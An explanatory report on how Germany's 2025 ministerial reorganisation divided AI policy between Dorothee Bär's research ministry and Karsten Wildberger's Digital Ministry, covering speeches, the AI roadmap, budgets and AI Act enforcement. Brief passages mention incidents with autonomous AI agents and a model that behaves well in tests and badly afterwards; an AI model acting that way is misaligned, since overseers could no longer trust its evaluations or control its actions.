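# Dorothee Bär and the 2025 division of AI policy between German ministries

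## How the 2025 decree divided responsibility for AI

Dorothee Bär has been Germany's Federal Minister of Research, Technology and Space since 6 May 2025, the day Friedrich Merz became chancellor and reorganised the federal ministries in a single decree. Merz removed schools and vocational training from the old education and research ministry, added space and technology policy, and gave the ministry its present name. In the same decree, he created the Federal Ministry for Digital Transformation and Government Modernisation (the Digital Ministry) under Karsten Wildberger. The research ministry funds AI research and computing centres, while the Digital Ministry prepares the German rules that accompany European AI law and steers the federal government's own IT. Several other ministries kept some responsibility for AI.

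Bär belongs to the Christian Social Union (CSU), the Bavarian sister party of Merz's Christian Democrats (CDU), and has sat in the Bundestag, the federal parliament, since 2002. According to *Dorothee Bär*, the German government's official biography, she was parliamentary state secretary in the ministry for transport and digital infrastructure from 2013 to 2018, then minister of state in the Chancellery and federal commissioner for digitalisation until 2021. Despite these eight years of government work on digital policy, the first ministry she led was not the digital ministry.

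Wildberger belongs to no party. He had been a manager at the electronics retail group Ceconomy, according to the technology news site heise online (*Digital Minister wants to make Germany the "driving force of Europe"*).

A German chancellor can reorganise ministries without a vote in parliament. Section 9 of the federal government's rules of procedure lets the chancellor set the outlines of each minister's portfolio. Merz's organisational decree (*Organisationserlass*) cites only that section as its basis and took effect immediately; the full text is in the federal law gazette (Bundesgesetzblatt) as *Organisationserlass des Bundeskanzlers* (2025). His predecessor, Olaf Scholz, had also reorganised ministries by decree on 8 December 2021, according to a question from the CDU/CSU group, then in opposition, which the government answered (Bundesregierung, 2022). Scholz renamed the ministry for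 transport and digital infrastructure the ministry for digital affairs and transport, and moved responsibility for video games from there to the economics ministry. Merz shortened the name to the ministry for transport and moved responsibility for video games to Bär's ministry.

Such a decree sets out only the outlines. The Federal Ministry of Research, Technology and Space announced in *Dorothee Bär is the new Minister of Research, Technology and Space* (2025) that the ministries involved would arrange the details among themselves. Parliament is involved later, when it votes on the budget.

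### Who held what before May 2025

In late 2024, the digital industry association Bitkom listed how responsibilities were divided at the time in *Für ein echtes Digitalministerium* ("For a real digital ministry"). Bitkom was campaigning for a new ministry and had reason to make the existing arrangement look scattered, but its list is easy to check because it names departments and units.

Before the decree, the transport ministry was responsible for basic questions of digital policy, representing Germany abroad on digital matters, and broadband and mobile networks. The economics ministry covered the digital economy, start-ups and competition policy. The interior ministry handled the digitalisation of public offices, government networks, cybersecurity and data protection, and had by far the most digital projects of any ministry. The finance ministry was merging the federal government's data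 centres and IT services. The education and research ministry, the predecessor of Bär's ministry, funded key technologies and was responsible for the national AI strategy.

AI law was handled separately. The EU AI Act, a 2024 regulation, sets rules for AI systems according to their risk and requires each member state to name supervisory authorities. One German ministry normally takes lead responsibility (*Federführung*) for such a measure, drafting the text and coordinating the other ministries. Before Merz's decree, two ministries shared the lead on the AI Act. One was the economics ministry; heise online calls the other the "Consumer Department", evidently the justice ministry, which lost the lead under the decree. According to heise, sharing the lead repeatedly caused annoyance and slow coordination, especially when Germany had to take a position in the EU. The Greens, who had been in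 the previous government, said Germany had repeatedly abstained on central digital laws, or had no agreed position, because several ministries held the lead together. They made this criticism in the preamble to a question that the Bundesregierung answered in *Neuordnung der Digitalpolitik* (2025).

A minister can also lead a programme but depend on other ministries for the legal changes in it. According to a Bundestag paper, the government told one of the parliament's committees in November 2025 that the research ministry would mainly coordinate the planned cuts to red tape in research, while other ministries would lead on most of the changes.

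### What the decree assigned

The decree has eighteen clauses, most of which have nothing to do with technology. These are the ones that bear on AI.

| Clause | Who received it | What moved | From |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIII | Education and family ministry | General, school and vocational education; lifelong learning | Research ministry |
| X | Research ministry | Basic questions of innovation and technology policy; development of digital technologies; High-Tech Agenda; gigafactories; SPRIND; space | Economics ministry |
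| XII.1 | Digital Ministry | Basic questions of digital policy; strategic foresight | Chancellery |
| XII.2 | Digital Ministry | Digital administration; control of federal IT; government networks | Interior ministry |
| XII.3 | Digital Ministry | Digital and data policy; digital infrastructure | Transport ministry |
| XII.4 | Digital Ministry | Digital policy; data-use law; digital economy; data availability; digital sovereignty | Economics ministry |
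| XII.5 | Digital Ministry | Most of the federal IT centre; sovereign cloud | Finance ministry |
| XII.6 | Digital Ministry | Lead responsibility for implementing the EU AI Act | Justice ministry |
| XIII | Digital Ministry | Approval of major federal IT spending | New power |

The High-Tech Agenda is the government's programme for six key technologies, including AI. SPRIND, the Federal Agency for Breakthrough Innovation, funds technology projects with a high risk of failure. A gigafactory here means a very large computing centre for training and running AI models. The EU wants such centres built under a joint programme. Digital sovereignty means, roughly, that a country can run its digital systems without depending on a few foreign suppliers.

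The decree mentions AI only once, in the compound "EU-AI-Act", and Merz assigned nobody "artificial intelligence" as a field. He could easily have done so, since clause X ends by confirming that quantum technologies and nuclear fusion, both listed next to AI in the High-Tech Agenda, stay with the research ministry. The decree also refers to gigafactories without adding "AI", although the research ministry has since treated the word as meaning AI computing centres. The Bundesregierung's *Bilanz des ersten Regierungsjahres der Bundesministerin für Forschung, Technologie und Raumfahrt* (2026), an answer to the Greens on Bär's first year, lists preparations for the European AI gigafactory scheme among the ministry's own work.

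So each ministry's responsibility for AI stems largely from broader policy areas. Bär's comes from technology policy, the High-Tech Agenda and the AI research budget that her ministry already had. Wildberger is responsible for the AI Act, and the rest of his role in AI comes from digital and data policy. Clause XVIII extends every transfer to its European and international aspects unless the decree provides otherwise, so both ministers also deal with AI at EU level.

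The division is least clear for the work of the economics ministry's former department for digital and innovation policy. Clause X transfers "the development of digital technologies" from the economics ministry to Bär, while clause XII.4 transfers its responsibility for "digital economy" and "digital sovereignty" to Wildberger. An AI model from a German company is a digital technology in development, a product of the digital economy and, if the government wants an alternative to American suppliers, a matter of digital sovereignty. The wording does not settle which of these three categories takes precedence.

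A year later, the overlap was visible in the Digital Ministry's organisation chart of 1 May 2026 (BMDS, 2026). The chart shows one unit for artificial intelligence, another for "AI in the federal government" with a chief AI officer, and a third for computing infrastructure and applications. A fourth covers national digital policy and the promotion of digital technologies (*Förderung digitaler Technologien*). The two ministries may have clearly agreed on how promotion differs from development, but an outsider could not work out the difference from the decree.

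Clause XIII gives Wildberger his only real control over his fellow ministers. Other ministries need his ministry's approval for IT projects that cost at least 500,000 euros a year or 3 million euros over their term, and for smaller projects of strategic importance. The Bundesregierung's *Ein Jahr Bundesministerium für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026), another answer to the Greens, reports that the Digital Ministry made AI one focus of its review of the 2027 budget plans. By the end of March 2026 the ministry had reviewed more than 200 projects, attached comments or conditions to more than 50 and rejected a few. This power covers what the state buys for itself, including IT for Bär's ministry, but not the grants her ministry gives to laboratories and companies.

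Some digital responsibilities stayed where they were. The interior ministry kept identity documents, its own data policy and the security authorities' special requirements for government networks. Its police and security work is exempt from the spending approval, as are defence, the foreign intelligence service and the tax administration. The interior minister also kept legal oversight of the Federal Office for Information Security, heise online reported, although Wildberger was to take charge of some of the office's tasks. The economics ministry kept legal oversight of the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecoms and other networks. The decree's list of transfers does not include competition law for digital markets, which Bitkom had wanted moved to a new digital ministry.

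The Chancellery gave up responsibility for the basic questions of digital policy. Heise judged this a downgrade, because the department that handled them had existed to keep the ministries' digital policies consistent, and others around the chancellor would now have to do that work.

### How posts and money followed

Under the decree, posts moved with their tasks, along with funding for staff and office costs at rates set by the finance ministry. The baseline was each unit's staffing on 1 January 2025, four months before the change of government, so a ministry gained nothing by emptying a unit before handing it over. The Digital Ministry was also to get staff to handle personnel, accounts and buildings, fixed at 10 percent of the specialist staff it took in. In all other cases, the rate for this overhead was at most 5 percent. The ministries had to report the remaining details to the head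 of the Chancellery by 1 August 2025.

The ministries missed the deadline. The government told the Greens that the Digital Ministry was still negotiating in the last week of July and could give no figures for units, posts or budget. In mid-August, two weeks after the deadline, the government's *100-Tage-Bilanz von Bundesministerin Dorothee Bär* (2025) reported that Bär's ministry had reached agreement with the education and transport ministries but had not yet completed talks with the economics ministry. Those were the talks that mattered for AI, because all of the technology policy in clause X came from the economics ministry.

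The changes the government could describe by then were mostly in education and space. Bär's research ministry gave up its department for general and vocational education, the unit for upgrading training, and parts of several others, including the one for basic questions of digitalisation and science education. It gained the transport ministry's units for satellite navigation and for the German Galileo authority, along with responsibility for the EU's earth observation programme Copernicus. On 6 November 2026, the Deutscher Bundestag reported in *Strukturelle Änderungen im Forschungsministerium* (2026) that the government had answered the AfD, the right-wing opposition party, in paper 21/8846 on staff and structural changes at the ministry.

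Dividing the money took longer than reorganising the ministries. On 24 September 2025 federal auditors still had no reliable information on the outcome of the talks, according to the Bundesrechnungshof's *Information über die Entwicklung des Einzelplans 30* (2025). The draft budget for 2026 therefore showed the research ministry as it was before the reorganisation, with 21.3 billion euros and 1,398 posts, including student aid and vocational training. The finance ministry expected parliament to make most of the adjustments during its deliberations. A week later, the Bundesrechnungshof's companion report, *Information über den beabsichtigten Einzelplan 24* (2025), had the word "intended" in its title because the Digital Ministry did not yet have a budget chapter. Comparisons of Bär's budget before and after May 2025 have to allow for this lag.

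In May 2026, the federal government counted roughly 546 posts transferred to the Digital Ministry, with another 14 due to follow from the interior ministry that summer. About 290 had come from the interior ministry and about 129 from the transport ministry. The economics ministry transferred 48, along with responsibility for the digital economy and data-use law. The justice ministry transferred 29, which covered the AI Act, better lawmaking and the reduction of bureaucracy. By headcount, Wildberger's ministry is therefore mainly a ministry for public administration and networks, and the AI rules are a small part of it.

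The overhead came to about 40 posts, or between 7 and 8 percent, less than the 10 percent in the decree. The transport ministry handed over 5 overhead posts with its 129. The ministries negotiated the details in their agreements, "according to professional criteria" in the government's description. Transferred posts were not enough to build a ministry, and in June 2025 the finance ministry (Bundesministerium der Finanzen, 2025) had asked the Bundestag's budget committee for 150 posts to set up the minister's office, the central departments and the new spending control. At the end of April 2026, 109 posts in the Digital Ministry were vacant, 13 of them in the department that contains the AI unit. By then the ministry had been running on its own IT for about a month.

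### One start-up, several ministries

Suppose that a start-up builds software that uses AI to sort job applications.

The company first wants a grant to develop a better model. The decree makes Bär responsible for the development of digital technologies and for SPRIND, which could fund a very risky idea. But many small companies apply instead to the Central Innovation Programme for SMEs, which Bitkom's map placed in the economics ministry. When the Greens asked in summer 2025 which ministry would run the programme in future, the federal government referred to unfinished talks with the economics ministry, so the company would have had to call around to find out.

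Responsibility for its legal duties is clearer, at least at ministry level. The EU AI Act classes software for selecting job applicants as high-risk and imposes obligations on documentation, data quality and human oversight. Wildberger's ministry leads the Act's implementation in Germany. Bär's ministry does not decide how the German law treats the model, even if the ministry paid for it.

If the company wants data from another firm under the EU's Data Act, which governs access to data from connected products, it again deals with the Digital Ministry. Responsibility is less clear for old application files, which are full of personal data. Bitkom had found the unit for data protection law in the interior ministry, and the decree does not list that unit among the transfers, but the Digital Ministry's chart has a unit called "data protection and data use". If a university partner wants public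 records for a study of hiring, the relevant legislation is the research data law that Bär's ministry has drafted.

Before May 2025, the ministry that funded the research was also responsible for vocational education and lifelong learning. Since clause VIII took effect, the education and family ministry under Karin Prien has been responsible for any programme to train employees to build or use the system. If a federal agency later buys the finished software for 500,000 euros a year or more, Wildberger's officials must approve the purchase, unless the agency is exempt.

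## What Bär says about the ministry's role and about AI

Bär presents the research ministry as the part of government that will bring Germany back to growth, and AI as one of several technologies that could help. She mentions AI only briefly in her 2025 Bundestag speeches. AI is the main subject of a television interview on 20 October 2026, in which she asked for its story to be told "much more positively" (*wesentlich positiver*).

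### The argument in the speeches

At the handover on 7 May 2025, Bär said that research and technology needed "greater prominence" in Germany to ensure growth and prosperity. She also called space strategically important for Germany as a business location. The version of her statement that the Federal Ministry of Research, Technology and Space published does not mention AI.

Eight days later Bär made the case at length in the Bundestag. The government's bulletin prints the speech as *Rede der Bundesministerin für Forschung, Technologie und Raumfahrt, Dorothee Bär* (2025) and gives Bär's later speeches the same title. Bär told members they could remember the ministry's abbreviation, BMFTR, by adding vowels to the last three letters to spell *Futur*, or "future", and called it the government's "ministry of the future" (*Zukunftsministerium*). She said Germany had no growth and was struggling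 to keep up in many new technologies, which endangered its economy, its way of life and above all its sovereignty. She wanted "all of technology and innovation policy in one hand", including space, because that would give it more force.

That description suits space better than AI, because the decree had already given Wildberger responsibility for the EU AI Act and the digital economy when Bär spoke.

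Bär opened a question session in the Bundestag on 8 October 2025 by saying that research and technology "make the difference everywhere" in a difficult geopolitical situation, and that a thriving economy is the basis for prosperity, the welfare state, security and freedom. Bär had just presented a prize named after Ludwig Erhard, West Germany's first economics minister, and took up Erhard's slogan "prosperity for all". Bär said the slogan did not mean always asking how big the cake was and how to share it more fairly, and that the government had to work much harder on the yeast.

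The yeast image contains a good argument. A country without growth can only move money from one group to another, and research is one of the few things a government can pay for that may raise output for decades. But Erhard's slogan is also a promise about who benefits, which the image leaves open. Five months later, Wildberger (2026) told the same parliament in *Rede des Bundesministers für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung, Dr. Karsten Wildberger* that AI's productivity gains had to reach people, because otherwise growth would not lead to prosperity.

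Bär also argues that Germany has strong research and has to turn more of it into products, which she calls "From Lab to Life". In the speech of 15 May she promised a common brand for programmes that connect research with its application, a bigger role for universities of applied sciences, and a law to free research from bureaucracy. She also wanted *Reallabore*, which are supervised trials of new technology under real conditions, for breakthroughs in AI and other areas. She borrowed a comparison from the head of SPRIND, who likened funding bold inventions to working in a chocolate factory and overcoming bureaucracy to rowing a galley. Bär wanted more of the first and less of the second.

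In the same speech, Bär said the time was over for *Bedenkenträgertum* (roughly, the habit of raising objections to everything), for half measures and for avoiding every risk. By risk she meant trying something new and failing. She was talking about research and business in general, so the passage is not evidence of how she sees the dangers of AI.

Two later cases support the worry about products. In March 2026, Wildberger described a young founder from Munich whose AI made production processes up to 20 percent more efficient and whose first customer was a company in the United States. Esther Menhard, a journalist with the Catholic news agency KNA, reported that the Canadian company Cohere had bought the German AI start-up Aleph Alpha. In *Ein Digitalminister auf Mission* (2026), she counts the purchase as the main result so far of a German-Canadian alliance for sovereign technology.

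Both cases involve more than research funding. The Munich founder already had a working product, and Wildberger blamed Germany's slower and more complicated legal framework. Siemens' chief executive, Roland Busch, made a similar complaint and threatened to direct most of a planned billion euros of AI investment to the United States and China unless the EU changed the AI Act, according to junge Welt's *Der Kanzler und das KI-»Korsett«*. Bär can pay for laboratories and trials, but Wildberger leads on the AI Act, and other ministries lead on most of the planned cuts to research bureaucracy. The March 2026 government bill that included an AI *Reallabor* was Wildberger's, and it put the trials under the Federal Network Agency.

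In her speeches, Bär presents AI as one of the six key technologies of the High-Tech Agenda. The other five are quantum technologies, microelectronics, biotechnology, climate-neutral energy (chiefly nuclear fusion) and climate-neutral mobility. She wants Germany to have its "nose in front" in all six. Spreading the effort makes sense because nobody knows which of them will succeed, and AI depends on microelectronics anyway. The list does not show how Bär would choose between them if money ran short.

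Bär tends to take her examples from fields other than AI. Science|Business' *Research, progress and a 'feel good' factor* (2025), an outside report on her first Bundestag speech as minister, highlighted space travel, a computer games unit and less bureaucracy. Her opening statement of 22 April 2026, before another question session, began with the Artemis moon mission and its German technology, then covered a quantum satellite, fusion, biotechnology start-ups, a model with a robotic arm and research on women's health. She mentioned the High-Tech Agenda and its coming roadmaps but did not name AI, although such statements last only a few minutes and members can then ask about any subject.

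Wildberger gives AI more weight than Bär does. In his March 2026 speech, he called it the most profound technology of the age and "perhaps the" chance for Germany.

### The interview of October 2026

On 20 October 2026 Bär spoke about AI on the public broadcaster ARD's breakfast programme. She was interviewed on the occasion of an investment summit in Berlin, where the government expected about 200 company heads. The business site Unternehmen-Heute published the news agency AFP's report of the interview under the title *Bundesforschungsministerin Bär fordert "positivere Erzählung" von KI*.

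Bär said there had always been upheavals and that life had gone on afterwards. "The silent films once demonstrated against the sound film too," she added. She said AI would begin a triumphal march in Germany, provided people used it. In her view, the country's *Mittelstand*, its small and medium-sized companies, had the greatest potential in the world for this, and everyone envied Germany for it.

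The last point is Bär's most specific one about AI, and it has some merit. Many of these companies are manufacturers. Wildberger had spoken in March of their "enormous treasures of data", and an American AI company would struggle to get a machine builder's records of thousands of production runs. If the value of AI lies in fitting it to particular machines and processes, Germany has many companies where that can be done.

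AFP's report contains no figures showing whether the potential is really the greatest in the world. Industry representatives did sound confident in junge Welt, a left-wing daily. Christian Korff, a manager at Cisco, which sells network equipment and has an interest in the spread of AI, said that AI had arrived in companies and that there was great curiosity about it. Gunther Kegel, who heads the industry association ZVEI, spoke of a sense of new beginnings and called for deregulation. These are impressions from interested parties, and they do not compare Germany with other countries. But if they are roughly right, gloomy stories are probably not holding companies back.

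Using AI is also in tension with being sovereign. Jutta Horstmann, who speaks for the Open Source Business Alliance, an association of open-source companies, told Menhard that the most powerful AI models in use in Germany currently come from the United States. A company that takes Bär's advice may therefore become more dependent on an American supplier. The summit had opened the day before with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on stage with Merz, and the government agreed to cooperate with the American chipmaker on AI development. This cooperation may well help German companies, but it does not obviously reduce the loss of sovereignty that Bär warned about in 2025.

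The film comparison is weaker. Cinema became a much larger business after sound arrived, so people who predicted its ruin were wrong. But the musicians who had accompanied silent films lost that work, so the fear was accurate for them. Someone worried about a job wants to know what will happen to workers, and the comparison offers reassurance only about the industry.

It also does not address the fears in the news that autumn. On 14 September 2026 the Science Media Center, which collects expert comments for journalists, published statements from nine researchers after Anthropic's chief executive had called for slower development of powerful AI models and other AI company heads had agreed. Hagendorff, Hennig and colleagues (2026), in *Verlangsamte KI-Forschung nötig?*, favoured regulation and evaluation and considered the risks real but hard to measure. A more positive story about AI in factories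 is compatible with that view, but to answer it, the story would need to include some way of finding out which models are safe to use.

### What Bär has said about risk, rules and jobs

A search found no dated public statements by Bär on the risks of AI, AI safety research, the EU AI Act or dependence on American or Chinese models. It also found none on AI and jobs, unless her remark about upheavals counts. The closest statements are her general warning about sovereignty and her wish for AI trials, both from May 2025.

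In 2025 Bär became co-chair of the steering committee of Plattform Lernende Systeme, a network of around 200 AI experts that discusses the opportunities and challenges of AI and its responsible use. Her co-chair is Claudia Eckert, an IT security specialist and president of the engineering academy acatech. The research minister and the president of acatech have chaired the network since 2017, so Bär holds the post because she is research minister. The announcement by Plattform Lernende Systeme (2025) does not quote her.

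AI safety research could easily have become a subject for the research ministry. Early in 2026 Antonio Krüger, head of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), called for a German AI safety institute that would track AI's risks and continuously advise the government. He said in DFKI's *2026 International AI Safety Report published* that other major AI nations were a step ahead. In June the federal government announced such an institute, modeled on the British one. Wildberger presented it, according to DPA's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute* (2026). Stern's *Bund plant KI-Sicherheitsinstitut für bessere Risikoanalyse* (2026) reported that the institute was meant to better assess the opportunities and risks of new models.

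### Wildberger's warnings and "Team Ja"

Wildberger has said a good deal more about risk, and it is not easy to fit it all together.

In his Bundestag speech of March 2026, Wildberger was optimistic about AI but also spent some time on people's fears. He said that AI would change the labour market, and that children who left their thinking to chatbots would lose creativity, resilience and moral judgement. He also argued that whoever regulates away every risk in advance leaves others to set the standards. He described safety as Germany's "moat" rather than a brake, because it gives the country an advantage over competitors in fields such as health care, where customers need to trust a product.

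By September, Wildberger's tone was more urgent. After incidents with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, he said "the risks are real" and called for an international authority modelled on nuclear oversight, FinanzNachrichten reported on 3 September in *Wildberger fordert globale KI-Behörde nach Vorbild der Atomaufsicht* (2026). On 26 September, Deutschlandfunk's *Wildberger regt internationale Regulierung an* reported that he wanted closer international cooperation on AI regulation. Three days later, he demanded more safety from AI companies, according to *Wildberger fordert mehr Sicherheit von KI-Unternehmen* (2026).

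The best-known nuclear body is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check nuclear material in its member states. Inspectors can count fuel rods, but a trained AI model is a set of files that its owner can copy. An AI authority would therefore probably have to watch the large computing centres and the few companies that train the most powerful models. Most of these are in the United States and China, so the authority would have little to inspect without those two countries. Germany's foreign minister, Johann Wadephul, addressed the United Nations in late September, just after President Trump had rejected stricter regulation. Wadephul nevertheless criticised the AI companies' voluntary commitments and wanted models tested before release, according to n-tv's *Wadephul warnt bei UN-Auftritt vor KI-Risiken* (2026).

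Wildberger's own ministry was more wary of rules at home. Its parliamentary state secretary, Thomas Jarzombek, said in mid-September that Europe concentrated too much on regulation and that the AI Act was very complicated and had not brought developers to Europe (Deutschlandfunk's *Bundesregierung* (2026), whose headline carried the assurance that the government took AI warnings very seriously). rbb's *Bundesdigitalministerium* (2026) reported that two days later he dampened hopes of simple solutions to AI's dangers. One can support both strict international checks on the makers of the most powerful models and lighter rules for a company that uses AI to sort screws.

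In November, at the government's digital summit in Berlin, Wildberger divided people more crudely into "Team Ja" (Team Yes), which he counted himself part of and invited everyone to join, and "Team Nein", the doubters. Menhard reports that the doubters included anyone who pointed to AI's risks or questioned whether it did what its makers promised. If that is a fair account of the speech, Wildberger's own remarks in September would have put him in Team Nein. However, Menhard's article is openly critical and quotes only the two team names from that passage.

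The main complaint in the article is that the summit left out social questions. Menhard writes that civil society groups either received no invitation or had to make do with side events. Kai Dittmann of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a civil rights organisation, felt that the summit lacked discussion of how easily people can reach a public office online, whether it protects their privacy, and whether they find reliable information. Dittmann also objected that company heads gave most of the answers about who benefits from AI, on a state-funded stage.

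Horstmann's criticism comes closer to Bär's request for a better story. Horstmann thought politicians were right to take up AI and steer it centrally, but she saw no positive vision of how the technology could serve society and no debate about where Germany does not want to use it. She thought the constant demand for more AI to avoid falling behind in a global race produced only "justified scepticism and also fears". Her association has a commercial interest in the open-source models she recommends as the remedy, but her point about fear does not depend on them. If she is right, a more positive story that leaves out what people fear will not help much.

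Menhard's article includes no reply from Wildberger. The March speech partly answers the criticism, because it dealt with jobs, children and the distribution of gains well before the summit. The criticism is therefore fair to the summit as Menhard describes it, but too sweeping as a judgement on everything Wildberger has said. He has since continued to emphasise the opportunities. In an interview with the news agency dpa, which the CDU's website summarised on 1 December 2026, he called growth rates beyond "four or five percent" realistic with more AI. On the same website, Kerl (2026), in *Bundesregierung fördert KI*, introduced him as a minister who would rather talk about AI's opportunities than its risks.

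## What the two ministries have done on AI since 2025

Since May 2025 the research ministry has mainly planned and funded AI projects. Its plan, the AI roadmap of May 2026, has 25 milestones for the years up to 2030. The Digital Ministry has taken a law through parliament, in force since 29 July 2026, and helped to found an AI safety institute. The institute started work in Berlin that summer, without a long-term budget or a settled legal form.

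### The AI roadmap

The High-Tech Agenda has a roadmap for each key technology. The research ministry published the AI roadmap, Hightech Agenda Deutschland's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), after talks with the federal states, companies and researchers. The ministry describes it as a first version and says it will keep developing it. In the roadmap, the ministry starts with a result, such as a certain number of start-ups, and then looks for measures that could bring it about, whereas governments often start with a funding programme and ask what it might achieve.

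The milestones serve four goals. Germany aims to earn 10 percent of its economic output with AI by 2030. It also aims to have more computing power, data and other AI capacity, play a central part in the next generation of AI, and use AI more in health care. The table shows the 17 milestones outside health care and lists the federal bodies in the same order as the roadmap.

| Milestone | By | Indicator | Federal ministries and agencies |
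|---|---|---|---|
| Test centres and supervised trials | 2028 | Number set up | Research, Digital, Agriculture, Federal Network Agency |
| Examples of AI moving from research into use | 2028 | 100 examples | Research, Agriculture, Environment, Economics |
| Smaller manufacturers using AI in core processes | 2029 | Over 50 percent | Labour, Economics, Research |
| More German AI products | 2030 | Number of competitive products | Research, Economics, Digital, Agriculture, Environment |
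| Four times as many AI start-ups as in 2025 | 2030 | 4,000 start-ups | Economics, Research, Digital, Environment |
| Lead market for industrial AI | 2030 | Market share; German robotics companies | Research, Economics, Agriculture, Labour |
| Public offices as major customers for AI | 2030 | Number of AI-based services and offers | Digital, Labour, Agriculture |
| More women in AI | 2030 | Share among students, researchers and staff | Research, Education and Family, Labour |
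| New supercomputers in Munich and Stuttgart | 2027 | Start of operation | Research |
| EU AI gigafactory | 2028 | Start of operation | Research, Digital |
| Leading location for data centres | 2030 | Capacity doubled; AI and high-performance capacity quadrupled | Digital, Research, Economics |
| Shared data for main uses of AI | 2030 | Fields covered; number of users | Research, Digital, Economics, Agriculture |
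| Wider access to AI and AI skills | 2030 | Number of offers; share of users | Research, Digital, Economics, Labour, Agriculture |
| Access to a powerful general AI model | 2027 | Publication; availability and use | Research, Economics |
| European frontier AI labs | 2028 | At least 3 labs; private capital raised | SPRIND |
| AI systems for particular fields | 2029 | 3 systems; their properties | Research, Economics |
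| A frontier AI model | 2030 | Publication; size; benchmark results | Research, SPRIND |

The health ministry is the only ministry listed beside the eight health milestones, which run from 2026 to 2029. Most of them concern data. For example, researchers should be able to link health data from different sources through a single pseudonym by 2029 and train AI on the linked data. Another target is for over 70 percent of health and care facilities to use AI for their documentation by 2028.

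The research ministry appears in 15 of the 25 milestones and the Digital Ministry in eight. They appear together in seven. The Digital Ministry appears without the research ministry only in the milestone on AI in public offices, which fits its responsibility for federal IT. The agriculture ministry appears in seven milestones.

The research ministry comes first in 12 of the lists and the Digital Ministry in 2. The roadmap contains no explanation of the order. If first place means lead responsibility, Bär's ministry is in charge of most of the plan, but the labour ministry leads on AI in smaller manufacturers, the milestone closest to her October interview. If the order means nothing, a member of parliament who wants to know why a milestone failed may have to ask four or five ministries.

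Some of the targets are easy to check, such as whether a gigafactory is running in 2028. The target of 4,000 start-ups implies about 1,000 in 2025, and officials can count them once they define "AI start-up". But "competitive" AI products have neither a target number nor a definition. The frontier model has no required benchmark score, so a mediocre model published in 2030 could meet the indicators without serving their purpose. The ministry calls the indicators starting points or first examples, and it could still tighten them.

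### What "AI-based" output could mean

The 10 percent goal has no indicator, and the ministry does not define "AI-based". German economic output is about 4.5 trillion euros a year, so the goal amounts to roughly 450 billion euros.

The market estimates at the end of the roadmap vary widely with the definition used. The data company Statista expects a German AI market of 53 billion euros in 2032, just over 1 percent of today's economic output. IW Consult, an economic consultancy, puts the potential gross value added at 440 billion euros in 2034. That is close to the goal, but it is an estimate of what AI could add, for a year that is four years after the deadline.

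A narrow definition would count only sales of AI products and services. Statisticians could collect those figures from companies, but on Statista's forecast Germany would miss the 10 percent goal by a wide margin. A broad definition would count everything produced by companies that use AI. The ministry expects practically every job in Germany to have some link to AI by 2030, so under that definition the country would pass 10 percent without government help.

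The most sensible meaning is probably the output that would not exist without AI. IW Consult's estimate comes closest to this, with 330 of its 440 billion euros coming from higher productivity and the rest from innovation. Output in this sense is also the hardest to measure. If a machine builder produces 5 percent more after introducing AI, economists have to work out what it would have produced without AI. They can compare similar companies that adopted AI earlier and later, but they would get a range that could easily be wider than the effect.

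None of the eight milestones under the goal requires such a study, so the ministries could reach all of them without anyone knowing what share of output AI accounted for.

### Money, computing centres and laboratories

The roadmap contains a long list of programmes, many of them older than the reorganisation. It does not give a cost for any milestone, and a footnote makes every federal measure subject to available funds. It also does not break down AI spending by ministry, so readers cannot tell from it whether Bär or Wildberger has more money for AI.

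Bär's ministry and the host states already pay for six AI research centres, including the DFKI and centres in Berlin, Munich and Tübingen. The ministry wants them to do more applied work. It also plans large projects in which AI developers and industrial users build models for a particular field, and a programme to take AI-based robots from the laboratory to the product stage.

Help for small companies is more scattered. The research ministry has AI service centres, the economics ministry has digital centres for the *Mittelstand*, and the labour ministry has "future centres". The EU and the states add innovation hubs, which the economics ministry coordinates, and several states have their own networks. The government wants to link these services more closely under the High-Tech Agenda.

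The government plans to have at least one gigafactory in Germany, with operations starting in early 2028. In May 2026 it still described its task as helping to coordinate strong German bids based on partnerships between industry and the state. That left less than two years to win the EU's approval, build the centre and connect it to the grid. The date looks optimistic, and a delay would also affect the ministry's target for national computing capacity, which includes the gigafactory.

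New supercomputers for university researchers in Munich (Blue Lion) and Stuttgart (Herder) are due to start in 2027, and the ministry wants companies to be able to use them commercially as well. The Greens also asked about a European approach, pointing to the European Commission's October 2025 plan for a virtual institute for AI in science, according to the Bundestag's *Strategien und Maßnahmen der Bundesregierung zur Nutzung künstlicher Intelligenz in Forschung* (2025).

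The boldest task in the roadmap falls to SPRIND, which is to help build at least three European frontier AI labs by 2028. These labs would research new kinds of models, develop their own and run products on a large scale. The plan includes a competition for unusual model designs, such as world models, which learn to predict how an environment will change. Backing several unusual designs makes sense for a country that cannot outspend the largest American companies on the usual one. Private capital is a useful indicator among those in the plan because investors will stop funding a lab that has nothing to sell, even if a ministry might continue.

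The ministry has set no milestone for research on the safety of advanced models. Safety is one of several qualities, including efficiency and sustainability, that could distinguish the three systems for particular fields, but a system needs only one of these qualities to count. The ministry also plans research on software engineering to support secure and trustworthy software, partly as a basis for AI. This may help with faulty code, but it would not obviously help with a model that behaves well in tests and badly afterwards.

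The Digital Ministry, led by Wildberger, has taken on more of this subject. It answered the AfD's questions from summer 2025 about autonomous behaviour in AI systems and the oversight of AI safety research. The answer appears in the Bundestag's *Risiken durch autonomes Verhalten von KI-Systemen und Maßnahmen der Bundesregierung* (2025).

### The German law for the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's obligations apply directly in Germany, but the Bundestag had to decide who would enforce them. Germany missed the EU's deadline for naming the authorities, which was 2 August 2025, three months after the Digital Ministry was created. In a question that the government answered in November, the Left party (Die Linke) complained about the missed deadline and objected that the draft budget for 2026 had no money for supervision (Bundestag, *Einsatz Künstlicher Intelligenz im Geschäftsbereich der Bundesregierung*,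 2025).

The cabinet adopted the bill on 11 February 2026, and the Bundestag first debated it on 20 March. A week later the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, adopted its opinion, which the Bundestag printed in *Stellungnahme des Bundesrates und Gegenäußerung der Bundesregierung* (2026). According to the Bundesrat's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), the Bundestag passed the bill on 11 June as planned.

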